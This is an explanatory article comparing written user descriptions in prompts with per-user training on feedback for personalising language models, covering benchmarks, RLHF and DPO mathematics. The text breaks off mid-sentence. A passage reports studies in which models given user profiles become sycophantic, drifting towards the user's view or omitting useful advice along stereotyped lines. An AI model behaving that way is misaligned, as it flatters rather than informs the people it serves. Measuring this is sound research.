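# Personalising language models: written user descriptions compared with training on feedback

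## What personalisation means and why stating preferences is a problem

Personalising a language model means fitting its answers to one person rather than to people in general. The direct way to do that is to ask the person what they want, but many people struggle to say. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed sixteen chatbot users for *Feedback by Design*. One could see that the assistant put things in the wrong positions in its visualisations, but found it difficult to describe where they belonged. This user repeated the request because that was easier than explaining, and gave up on feedback once the assistant had got basic things wrong more than twice. Another interviewee said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives."

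Somebody in this position can still look at two charts and point to the better one. A model could therefore be trained on people's ratings or choices instead of being given a written description. Whether that serves a person better depends on how models work as much as on how people express themselves.

### Prompts, weights and human feedback

A language model is a program that continues text. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing which words tend to follow which, and it builds an answer one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The text it continues is called the prompt. In a chat product, the prompt can include a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company running the product places before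 the user's messages. A user description, meaning text about the person's preferences or circumstances, can also go in the system prompt.

Anyone who wants different answers from a language model can change the text it is given or change its weights. New text takes effect immediately and is easy to remove. Changing the weights requires fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants.

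The dominant way to fine-tune a language model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which doesn't require anyone to write down what makes an answer good. People see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many of these choices to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

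Standard RLHF is a form of pooled fine-tuning, which trains one model on many people's feedback without taking into account who gave which rating. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that if six out of ten raters preferred the first answer, the reward model puts the chance of preferring it at 60 per cent for every user, including the four who chose the other one. They call this majority voting. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that the resulting model suits an "average user" who may not exist. Personalised fine-tuning links each rating to the person who gave it, so that the model can behave differently for each person.

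### Where the information comes from and where it is kept

People who set prompting against training usually run two questions together. The source of the information is a separate matter from its storage.

A user can state a preference in a survey, a request or a self-description, or somebody can infer it from what the user chooses, which economists call a revealed preference. The two can disagree, and behaviour isn't always the better guide. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. A model fitted to those requests would give them, while a model fitted to the goal of learning might give hints.

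Information about a user's preferences, whatever its source, is stored either as readable text or as numbers produced by training. ChatGPT's custom instructions are the clearest example of stated preferences stored as text. Boston College's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes one box for what the user would like ChatGPT to know and another for how it should respond. A model can also put observed preferences into text by summarising a person's past chats. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o condense each participant's conversations and ratings into a short profile for the system prompt.

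Training can likewise start from either source. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) trains a model called Janus on 197,000 system messages expressing different tastes, so that it will follow new ones. Li and colleagues' method instead uses a person's ratings to learn a user embedding, a set of numbers that represents that person and goes into the model in place of a written description.

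| | Kept as text | Kept as learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the user | Custom instructions typed into ChatGPT | Janus, which Lee and colleagues trained to follow written profiles |
| Observed in what the user does | A memory summary that a model writes from past chats | The user embedding that Li and colleagues learn from ratings |

The table's categories overlap slightly. Janus's weights store a general ability to follow descriptions, but each person's wishes are still supplied as text. The profiles that Kirk and colleagues used drew on both participants' ratings and what they had written about themselves. The table still separates two arguments that sound alike. If people cannot put their preferences into words, that is an argument against asking them for a description, but not against using text, since a model can write the text from their choices.

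The word "implicit" has several meanings in this literature, which makes it harder to read. Li and colleagues call a preference explicit when it appears in a text description and implicit when it shows only in ratings. Sharma and colleagues, like Gârbacea, call ratings explicit and use "implicit" for feedback such as clicks, time spent or edits. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) applies the word to what users type next, such as praise or a reworded request. Kirk and colleagues call personalisation explicit when it is stored in a prompt and implicit when it is stored in weights. The term is also ambiguous in research on recommender systems, where *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) points out that it can refer to a lack of intention or a lack of awareness, and that people now click on purpose to steer what a platform shows them.

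The terms "comparative feedback" and "behavioural signals" avoid most of this confusion. Comparative feedback is a deliberate rating, ranking or choice between answers, and the preferences in it are implicit only in that nobody has put them into words. Behavioural signals are traces people leave without meaning to give feedback, such as message length, rephrasing or time spent.

### What the case for training assumes

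Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that prompting normally requires users to "fully articulate their preferences", which is often impractical, and that their method removes this need. This argument for training each user's feedback into the model rests on several assumptions, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

The case for training on feedback assumes, first, that people cannot state their preferences well enough. Researchers on human-computer interaction call the gap between what a user intends and the prompt they write the "gulf of envisioning", and Ziems and colleagues report that users consistently underspecify their instructions. Even sincere statements can be too general to help. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with the ratings they gave, and found that the stated priorities gave little indication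 of which concrete features people rated highly.

Prompting can also fail at application, the step from a stated preference to a response that respects it. One of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees had to tell an assistant "No, I want you to do what I said earlier." Better wording would not have helped this person, who needed a model that follows instructions more reliably. Lee and colleagues set out to build such a model after finding in early trials that open models, unlike commercial ones, could not adapt to unfamiliar system messages.

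A user can get an unwelcome answer because they described their preferences badly or because the model failed to act on a good description. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) separated these two failures in an experiment that used gambles instead of chat answers. Its 267 subjects chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then, with those choices still in view, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf for real money. Afterwards they made their own choices in 13 new pairs. An agent that had only the earlier choices predicted 74 per cent of the new ones, and an agent that had only the written instructions predicted 71 per cent. When a model wrote the instructions instead of the subjects, the gap almost disappeared. The agent could evidently act on good instructions, so most of the loss came from how the subjects put their preferences into words.

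The gap was three points, in a task with far fewer dimensions than tone or layout. Neither agent was trained, and the past choices went into the prompt just as the instructions did. The experiment is therefore evidence for observing people's choices, but it doesn't show whether their preferences should be trained into a model's weights.

Even if prompting does lose something important, it doesn't follow that each user needs personalised fine-tuning. A model trained on everybody's ratings may already give a user most of what they want, so comparing a prompted model only with a personalised one cannot show whether the individual's own feedback made the difference. Kirk and colleagues therefore included such a pooled model in their blind experiment with real users, and the personalised model had only a marginal advantage over it.

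Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that one user's interactions are often too few for a system to learn much from, which is why some methods borrow data from groups of similar users. Rating answers is also work, and people mostly skip it. In a sample of 40,000 chat sessions in *UXBench* (2026), users pressed the dislike button 65 times and repeated a request 10,337 times. A method that relies on ratings instead of written descriptions therefore still requires work from users, and it may not require less.

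### Text as the better carrier

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, agree that a system should learn from behaviour, but object to storing the result as numbers. Such a user embedding is useless outside the model that learned it, and the user cannot read or correct it. They instead trained a model to turn a person's history into a written summary that other models can use and the person can read and edit. Some of this is already common practice. OpenAI includes custom instructions in the data that ChatGPT users can export, and users who change their minds can rewrite those instructions for future chats.

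Personalising through text also has drawbacks. Gârbacea notes that a prompt has limited room, so a long history must be reduced to a summary that loses detail, and argues that prompts guide surface behaviour more easily than they reshape the underlying reasoning. The resulting proposal is to use prompts for the immediate situation and training for stable tastes. Ziems and colleagues note that training for individuals needs a good deal of data from each person, can overfit to that person's patterns, and takes more computation.

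Written instructions seem to convey a user's tastes well once those tastes are known, at least in matters of style. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate how tastes vary. From those estimates they drew hypothetical users, each a set of numerical tastes, and turned each user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their statistical model predicts that the user would prefer the instructed answer to the ordinary one 68 per cent of the time. Picking the most suitable answer from ten different models does about as well, at 65 per cent.

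No person judged these answers, and 42 per cent of the gain from instructions came from a taste for links, which the statistical model counts in an answer's favour whether or not they work. The hypothetical users also didn't have to put their tastes into words, because the researchers already knew those tastes and wrote the instructions from them. The result is therefore evidence about how well models apply stated preferences, not about how well people can state them.

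### One good default for most people

Another objection is that personalisation of either kind is mostly unnecessary. Gârbacea, who disagrees, presents the case fairly. Models with pooled training already serve hundreds of millions of people, many of them satisfied, and the further gain may not justify the complexity, expense and safety risks. A common default also gives everyone the same expectations and gives auditors one system to examine. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never seen the alternative, that averages hide the people whom the majority's taste serves badly, and that style can vary while standards of accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement about a withdrawn update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI concedes that "a single default can't capture every preference".

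How much users lose when they are given a default is partly an empirical question. Fradkin and colleagues used the single model that best suits the average user as their baseline. For each request, picking whichever of ten models' answers would best suit the average user was predicted to beat that baseline in 54 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no gain. Picking the answer to suit the particular user's tastes raised the predicted figure to 65 per cent.

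The default works much better for some features than for others. With accuracy held equal, only 9 per cent of users prefer shorter answers, so a fairly full answer suits nearly everyone. But no single setting for tables or emoji can please everyone. The average user mildly likes both, yet 42 per cent would rather have no table and 46 per cent dislike emoji.

A default model also has some information about the user, because it reads the conversation. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that a user profile adds less as the conversation becomes more informative. Kirk and colleagues suggest a related reason why pooled training can look personal: people with different tastes tend to ask about different things, so a model that learns what suits each kind of request also learns something about the people who make it.

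Fradkin and colleagues could not distinguish in the Arena votes between lasting differences among people and changes in one person's taste from vote to vote, and they assumed in their figures that the differences last. If many do not, a written description and a user embedding will both be out of date by the next request, and a default model that reads the request carefully will be harder to improve on than 65 against 54 suggests.

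## User descriptions in the prompt: how they work and how reliably models apply them

If a prompt contains "I'm vegetarian" and ends with a question about dinner, the most likely continuation suggests a meatless meal. Most personalisation in commercial products relies on text of this kind. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for example, extract facts about users from past chats and feed them into later ones (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026, *When Personalization Misleads*).

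A person or a program still has to write the user description, and the result depends heavily on the method, as an invented example shows. Nadia is a 41-year-old nurse who doesn't eat meat. In February she asked a chatbot for a lentil recipe for one and chose the shorter of two answers. In May, while asking about sofa beds, she mentioned that her sister and two nephews had moved in. Now she asks what to cook on Sunday.

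| Where the text comes from | What the model reads before the question |
|---|---|
| Nadia's own description | "I'm vegetarian and I like simple food." |
| Demographic facts | "Female, 41, nurse, single." |
| Passages retrieved from her history | "Can you give me a lentil recipe for one? I don't eat meat." |
| A summary that a model writes from her history | "Vegetarian. Cooks for one. Chooses short recipes over long ones." |

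Only the summary includes Nadia's preference for short recipes, which she has never stated, because it draws on her choice in February. The demographic facts don't even include that she is vegetarian. None of the four texts mentions her relatives, and both the retrieved passage and the summary make the model more likely to suggest a meal for one.

### Four ways to build the text

A description that the user writes is the easiest kind for a product to implement, because the product only has to copy it into the system prompt. However, the user has to know what to write, and the product then sends the text with every request, even when it is irrelevant.

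Demographic facts are easy to collect, but they describe a group, so the model has to guess how closely the individual resembles it. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a benchmark for inferring preferences from chat histories, reports lower accuracy on preferences that go against a stereotype. Models can also give demographic facts a lot of weight. In *Attn-GS*, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. When a small Llama model recommended a film based on someone's viewing history, age, gender and occupation received the most attention. Film titles received more attention after the researchers fine-tuned the model on the task.

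Zeng and colleagues then had GPT-4o pick which of five films a person had watched. It was right 45.1 per cent of the time when given demographic facts and past titles, and 48.4 per cent when also given ratings. With genres, release years, plot summaries and rating times, it was right only 39.0 per cent of the time. The demographic facts and titles were given together, so this comparison doesn't show how much the demographic facts contributed.

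Retrieval selects passages afresh for each request. An embedding model turns every past message into a list of numbers, so that messages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the new request, and the system copies the few closest messages into the prompt. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, object that this finds messages on the same subject, whether or not they affect the answer. Nadia's message about sofa beds doesn't resemble a question about food, yet it changes how much she should cook. They propose scoring a past message *c* by how much it raises the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer *a* to a question *q*:

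score(*c*) = log p(*a* | *q*, *c*) − log p(*a* | *q*)

A score of zero means the message made no difference. Scoring requires the correct answer, which nobody knows when a real user asks, so the researchers used scored examples to train a model to pick out useful messages and answer from them. After training, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, averaged 84.9 per cent accuracy on four memory benchmarks, compared with 64.1 per cent when the untrained model read everything the user had written.

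Most of that rise came from training the model to work with retrieved messages, rather than from better selection. An untrained Qwen3.5-9B reached 66.1 per cent even when the researchers chose its messages with the score itself, calculated from the correct answers. A model they trained on messages chosen by ordinary similarity reached 82.6 per cent.

The remaining method is to have a model read the history in advance and write a short profile to include in every later prompt. Zeng and colleagues report that a good summary performs almost as well as the full history at a fiftieth of the length. A summary can also do better, because a model reading a long history has to find what matters in it. Liu and colleagues had the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model choose items and replies for users across nine tests. It averaged 59.0 per cent with raw histories and 75.1 per cent with summaries from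 a model they had trained to write them. One exception was PersonaMem, a 2025 benchmark by Jiang and colleagues built on long conversations with invented people, where the Qwen model scored 61 per cent with the raw history and 58 per cent with the summary.

### Summaries trained to predict choices

Nobody has a correct summary of a person for a model to imitate, so *RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) judged a summary by how well it helped another model predict that person's choices. A small Gemini model summarised a list of 50 films, products or places that somebody had rated. A larger Gemini model then used only the summary to pick that person's next choice from four options. Reinforcement learning rewarded the small model for correct picks, with a bonus for brevity, which made summaries with high rewards more likely. As in RLHF, a penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its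 original behaviour.

After training, the model's summaries predicted the next choice 13.4 per cent better, in relative terms, than its summaries before training. They also beat the complete list of past choices by 12.4 per cent while taking up about a quarter of the space. Training helped on 16 of 19 other tests, which used new tasks or new kinds of product. It made the summaries more useful for predicting which cities people visited, but less useful for predicting their age.

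Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger Gemini model directly on predicting the next choice. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on that task but failed completely at every other task.

PLUS, a later method by Nam and colleagues, applies the idea to chatbots. It uses reinforcement learning to train a summariser so that a reward model can use the summary to predict which of two answers the user preferred. Comparative feedback thus ends up as text. These methods change a model's weights, but all users share the trained summariser, and only the summary is personal.

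Liu and colleagues use a similar reward, the probability that another model assigns to the user's actual choice after reading the summary. They also reward summaries that work well as a starting point for later updates, which discourages summaries that fit only the next choice. Specialised training still seems to give an advantage over large commercial models. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) compared a trained summariser with GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5, which were only prompted. On one of three datasets, the right item appeared among the top ten predictions 31 per cent of the time with the trained model's profiles, 28 per cent with Claude's and 25 per cent with GPT-5.1's.

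Liu and colleagues tested whether their summaries carry over between models by giving the same ones to Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, neither of which they had used in training. With both models, the trained summariser's output gave better results than the untrained version's in all four groups of tests. The gain was largest for choosing between replies in the kind of data the summariser had trained on, where accuracy rose from 60.5 to 73.9 per cent with Qwen2.5 and from 52.2 to 69.9 per cent with GPT-OSS. In the other tests, the gain was between one and four points.

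Summaries were less reliable when used for a different task. A model using summaries of people's conversational preferences predicted which of two news articles they would read with 74.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Summaries of news clicks were almost useless for choosing chatbot replies, with 51.1 per cent accuracy.

TALLRec, a model trained on recommendation and given the raw history, was better at recommendation than a model without that training that was given a summary. It picked the right news article 82.0 per cent of the time, against 71.4 per cent with the summary, and the right film 97.9 per cent of the time, against 75.8 per cent. Like the fine-tuned Gemini model, TALLRec lost its advantage outside the task it was trained for, scoring 47.4 at writing chatbot replies, against 62.4 with the summary.

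### Training models to follow descriptions

Even a good description helps only if the model acts on it. Lee and colleagues trained Janus to do this with a large set of artificial system messages. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, instead started from ordinary preference data, in which people choose one of two answers without saying why.

Llama 3.1 405B read each pair of answers and described, in one sentence, a person who would prefer the chosen one. For example, someone who picks a bare web address over a full explanation might be a direct person who likes concise sources. Llama also described a person who would prefer the rejected answer, since an unpopular answer can still suit some people. GPT-4o then judged from the descriptions which answer each person would prefer, and picked the intended one 91 per cent of the time.

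The researchers supplemented the data with the descriptions of people who would prefer the chosen answers, then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on it. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely and the alternative less likely without a separate reward model. They trained another copy on the same choices without descriptions, then gave both models descriptions in their prompts. An AI judge found that the model trained with descriptions tailored its answers better in 45.8 per cent of comparisons and worse in 26.7 per cent, with ties in the rest.

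The improvement was larger for people who would prefer the rejected answers. Standard training already serves people with common tastes, whether or not the model uses their descriptions.

The AI judge agreed with two of the researchers about tailoring only 62 per cent of the time, so a small test with people is useful evidence. Eight students wrote 144 descriptions and rated the answers. They found that the model trained with descriptions gave clearly more personal responses to requests for advice and was no worse at answering the question. The improvement was slight on requests from general chatbot dialogues. The benefit of training on descriptions that a model inferred therefore carried over to descriptions that people wrote. Balepur and colleagues left open whether people can describe their needs accurately.

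The trained model also adapted to descriptions that were irrelevant or manipulative, which could make its answers biased or inaccurate. Balepur and colleagues suggest training models on examples of descriptions they should ignore.

### Remembering a stated preference

Testing whether a model applies a preference is easiest when the user has already stated it, because a bad answer then can't be due to a missing preference. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, PrefEval, from 1,000 preferences, each paired with a request for which the obvious answer would go against it. For instance, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers inserted unrelated conversation between the two, in some tests about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

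Each preference came in three versions. The user stated it in a sentence, showed it by accepting or rejecting suggestions, or revealed it in passing during a longer conversation about something else. Claude 3 Sonnet marked the answers, and the researchers found errors in 5 per cent of the 200 marks they checked.

The results in early 2025 were poor. The table shows the percentage of restaurant recommendations that respected a plainly stated preference, with and without a one-sentence reminder to consider what the user had said earlier.

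| Model | After 10 turns | After 10 turns, with reminder | After 300 turns | After 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

The reminder didn't repeat the preference, so Gemini's rise from 7 to 91 per cent in the short conversation means it could find and use the preference but usually didn't without a reminder. In the long conversation, the same reminder didn't help Gemini or Claude, although o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, still scored 98 per cent.

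In June 2026, Qin and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5-9B answered 98 of 99 PrefEval questions correctly after reading everything the user had written. The test was multiple choice, which is easier than writing a recommendation from scratch, and even Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, got 79 per cent in the same format. The difference between these two small models still shows progress in recognising a stated preference, but it doesn't show how often a model would apply that preference unprompted in its own answer.

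The same Qwen model scored only 36.5 per cent on PersonaMem, a test in which users' circumstances change over time and guessing scores 25 per cent. The older Llama model scored 48.6 per cent, but the test had just 74 questions about three invented people, too few to rank the two models reliably. Qwen reached 75.7 per cent after Qin and colleagues' training, so a model of that size can answer most of the questions. Larger models also struggle when users only hint at what they want. On *PersonaMem-v2*, versions of GPT-5 inferred such preferences correctly 40 to 55 per cent of the time.

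### Preferences that change

A user description can be accurate when it is written and wrong six months later. To find out how often this happens, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants repeatedly rated 52 everyday preferences. They also described an experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. After 17.5 per cent of these experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

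The researchers used these figures to generate six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. A life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without saying what they now prefer, much as Nadia mentioned her relatives. Later conversations sometimes reveal the new preference. At the end, a model must choose which of five replies suits the user. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference. The researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history, so the benchmark is unusually hard and a model can score below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

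Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main comparison, with 52.8 per cent, and ten models scored below 20 per cent. When models chose wrongly on a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly. Their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects appeared in every model, but they were small compared with the overall difficulty of the test, since the models also did badly on preferences that had never changed. When the researchers rewrote a subset of the conversations so that users stated their preferences plainly, average accuracy rose only from 27.0 to 27.9 per cent.

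Li, Paranjape and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent and a Gemini 4 model scored 63.5 per cent. Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations, a few thousand tokens, didn't improve either score. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and the Gemini 4 model's by 11. For Nadia, that sentence might be "I cook for four now."

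With that sentence in place, one model would still have been wrong about half the time and the other about a third. Some of those errors may come from the questions. Three people read the life event and the old preference for 60 questions, and the majority picked the intended new preference for only 87 per cent of them.

Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.2 per cent when it read ten turns found by keyword search instead of the whole history, and slightly lower still when the search used embeddings. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event less often than random selection would have, because somebody describing a new job or a diagnosis doesn't use the words of a later question about, say, restaurants. Written notes also lowered scores. The two newer models took notes on the relevant conversations, with an instruction to record changed preferences,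 and then answered from the notes. GPT-6 Astra fell from 27.0 to 21.5 per cent and Gemini 4 from 58.0 to 42.0.

These results support asking the user. A system that learns from behaviour must either wait for new behaviour to reveal a change or infer the change from an event, and even recent models do the latter unreliably. A user who can edit their description can add the missing sentence in a few seconds, if they notice it is needed.

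### Descriptions that get in the way

A model can also apply a description where it isn't relevant. Nadia's profession, for example, doesn't matter to a question about compound interest, but it is still in the prompt and can influence the whole answer.

Sun and colleagues studied factual questions that a model answers correctly on its own but wrongly after reading the user's history. They built a test of 1,000 questions, half about facts and half about the user, and tried four ways of giving three open models from 2024 profiles or retrieved passages. Factual accuracy fell further as they included more of the history.

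The researchers also simulated learning by having very small language models, acting as students, question larger models, acting as teachers, about 100 facts the students didn't know. Students whose teacher had access to a personal history were 10.5 per cent less accurate on average than students with an ordinary teacher. No people took part, and a human learner might notice an odd answer that a very small model accepts.

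Their remedy compares the model's internal activity with and without the user's history, and a small classifier estimates whether the history is distorting a factual answer. If the risk is high, the method subtracts the difference, so that the model answers as if the history were absent. If the risk is low, it adjusts the activity only slightly. When Qwen2.5-14B had a written profile in its prompt, the method raised its score on factual questions from 24.0 to 81.2 per cent, while its score on personal questions fell from 49.6 to 48.4. These scores compare methods on a specially built test and don't measure how often a profile distorts answers to ordinary questions. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models don't have.

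User descriptions can cause problems besides factual errors. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with no information about the user, with a profile of ten attributes, with retrieved conversations, and with both the profile and the conversations. They scored needless mentions of the profile, the share of useful suggestions that an answer included, and sycophancy, which here means drifting towards the user's view on questions that call for a neutral or critical answer. Higher scores are better in each column below, and the arrow shows the change from adding a profile.

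| Model | Avoiding needless mentions | Useful suggestions included | Avoiding sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86.3 | 87.4 → 34.2 | 76.2 → 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 26.5 | 86.2 → 40.1 | 49.0 → 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 → 10.7 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 55.1 → 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 → 60.0 | 77.8 → 50.4 | 100 → 46.5 |

Profiles caused more problems than retrieved conversations, which on their own led to few needless mentions. This is probably because the retrieval system first decided whether a request needed any history, whereas the profile was always present. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8 per cent of the sycophantic answers they tested switched to the opposite side, so in one sense the models were applying the description very reliably.

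Some of these problems are more serious than others. An answer that mentions the user's job for no reason is irritating but usually still correct, and a profile lowered accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 4.3 per cent. Some users may want a shorter list of suggestions. The more worrying finding is that the omissions varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health, so a stereotype could cause people to miss useful advice. Wang and colleagues accept that some behaviour they count as a risk, such as adjusting to a user's mood, could be welcome in a companion app.

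Having the model first consider whether it needed the profile and the retrieved conversations nearly eliminated needless mentions in Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score rose from 15.6 to 91.0. This step helped much less with the other problems. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro included 36.3 per cent of useful suggestions, up from 22.1 but far below the 71.3 per cent it included without any information about the user. Its score for avoiding sycophancy rose only from 0.4 to 21.0.

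Better models have not reduced these failures as clearly as they have reduced forgetting. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer needless mentions, with scores rising from 46.8 for the smallest to 60.0 for the largest (higher is better throughout). But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7, far below the 79.8 of the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 rarely mentioned a profile without reason, but when given one it was far more sycophantic than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, scoring 10.3 against 64.6.

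## Training on a user's feedback: how it works

Nadia chose the shorter of two lentil recipes. A summariser can turn that choice into a sentence for the prompt. Training instead uses it to adjust numerical parameters, which requires a formula linking a person's choice to the quality of the two answers. Most methods that learn from comparisons use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

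### From a choice to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a score, its reward, and that people usually choose the answer with the higher reward. Let *x* be the request, *a* the answer the person chose, *b* the one they rejected, and *r*(*x*, *a*) the reward of *a*. The probability of choosing *a* over *b* is then

P(*a* over *b*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

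The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

RLHF fits a reward model to people's choices and then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do both in one step. They start from the known solution to the second problem. Let π(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the model in training gives answer *a*, and π₀(*a* | *x*) the probability that the original model gives it. The best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the original is

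π(*a* | *x*) = π₀(*a* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *a*)/β) / Z(*x*)

Here β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and Z(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Calculating Z(*x*) exactly would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But it is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

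*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) = β log[π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*)] − β log[π(*b* | *x*) / π₀(*b* | *x*)]

The right-hand side, called the margin, contains no reward model. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*)] − β log[π(*b* | *x*) / π₀(*b* | *x*)])

Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. Suppose β is 0.1, the log-ratio of the chosen answer is +2 and that of the rejected answer is −1. The chosen answer is now e², or about 7.4, times as likely as before, and the rejected answer is about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The modelled probability that the person prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.3), about 0.57, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), about 0.55. At the start of training both log-ratios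 were zero, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

Each further adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong choice, here 0.43, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

In this example, the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of e³, about 20, but the modelled preference is only 57 per cent. When β is small, fitting even a mild preference in the data therefore requires a large change in what the model writes.

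### Why pooled training acts as a majority vote

Suppose ten users compare the same long and short answers to the same request. Seven choose the long one and three the short one. If *d* is the reward of the long answer minus the reward of the short one, the total loss is

−7 log σ(*d*) − 3 log σ(−*d*)

Each of the seven users pushes *d* up by 1 − σ(*d*), and each of the three pushes it down by σ(*d*). The pushes balance when 7 × (1 − σ(*d*)) = 3 × σ(*d*), which gives σ(*d*) = 0.7 and *d* = log(7/3), about 0.85. At this point σ(*d*) equals the long answer's share of the vote, and Li and colleagues prove that the same holds for any split.

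If the seven always want long answers and the three never do, the correct probabilities are 1 and 0 respectively. The pooled figure of 0.7 is off by 0.3 for each of the seven and by 0.7 for each of the three. Li and colleagues also prove that the smaller group's error grows with the size of the majority. With nine users against one, the error is 0.1 for each of the nine and 0.9 for the one.

The trained language model is usually more one-sided than the vote. By the formula for the best trade-off, training multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by e^(0.85/β), which equals (7/3)^(1/β). This factor is about 5.4 when β is 0.5 and about 4,800 when β is 0.1. With β at 0.1, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would almost never give the short one afterwards.

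*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of an even split, in which one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one. Training on their pooled feedback gives the two answers about the same reward, which suits neither user.

Li and colleagues tested the seven-to-three case on summaries of Reddit posts. They took the ten workers who had rated the most summaries in a public dataset and replaced their real choices with a rule, so that seven always chose the longer summary and three the shorter. After ordinary DPO, the model ranked pairs of summaries correctly 75 per cent of the time for the majority and 25 per cent for the minority.

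Training pools users' votes only when the model's input is identical. If one user's prompt contains "I like short answers", the input differs, and a model trained on everybody's choices can learn to respond to it differently. Balepur and colleagues' training with inferred descriptions relies on this. Majority voting therefore affects only differences between people that the input doesn't reveal. One remedy is to add something to the input that tells users apart, which doesn't have to be words.

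### User embeddings in P-RLHF

Li and colleagues call their version of this remedy personalised RLHF, or P-RLHF. A language model first converts each token of its input into a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3 8B, which Li and colleagues used in one experiment). P-RLHF uses a technique called soft prompting, which places additional lists in front of the request, as if the prompt began with a few extra words. These lists don't have to match real words, so training can set them to whatever values work best.

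The user embedding has two parts. The explicit part comes from any text about the user, such as demographic facts or a self-description. The model converts this text into numbers as it does any other text, so this part is ordinary prompting. The implicit part is tied to the user's ID number and is learned from their ratings. In the main experiments, it took up the space of ten tokens. The model reads the implicit part first, then any text about the user, then the request.

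In the individual version, user *i* has the embedding

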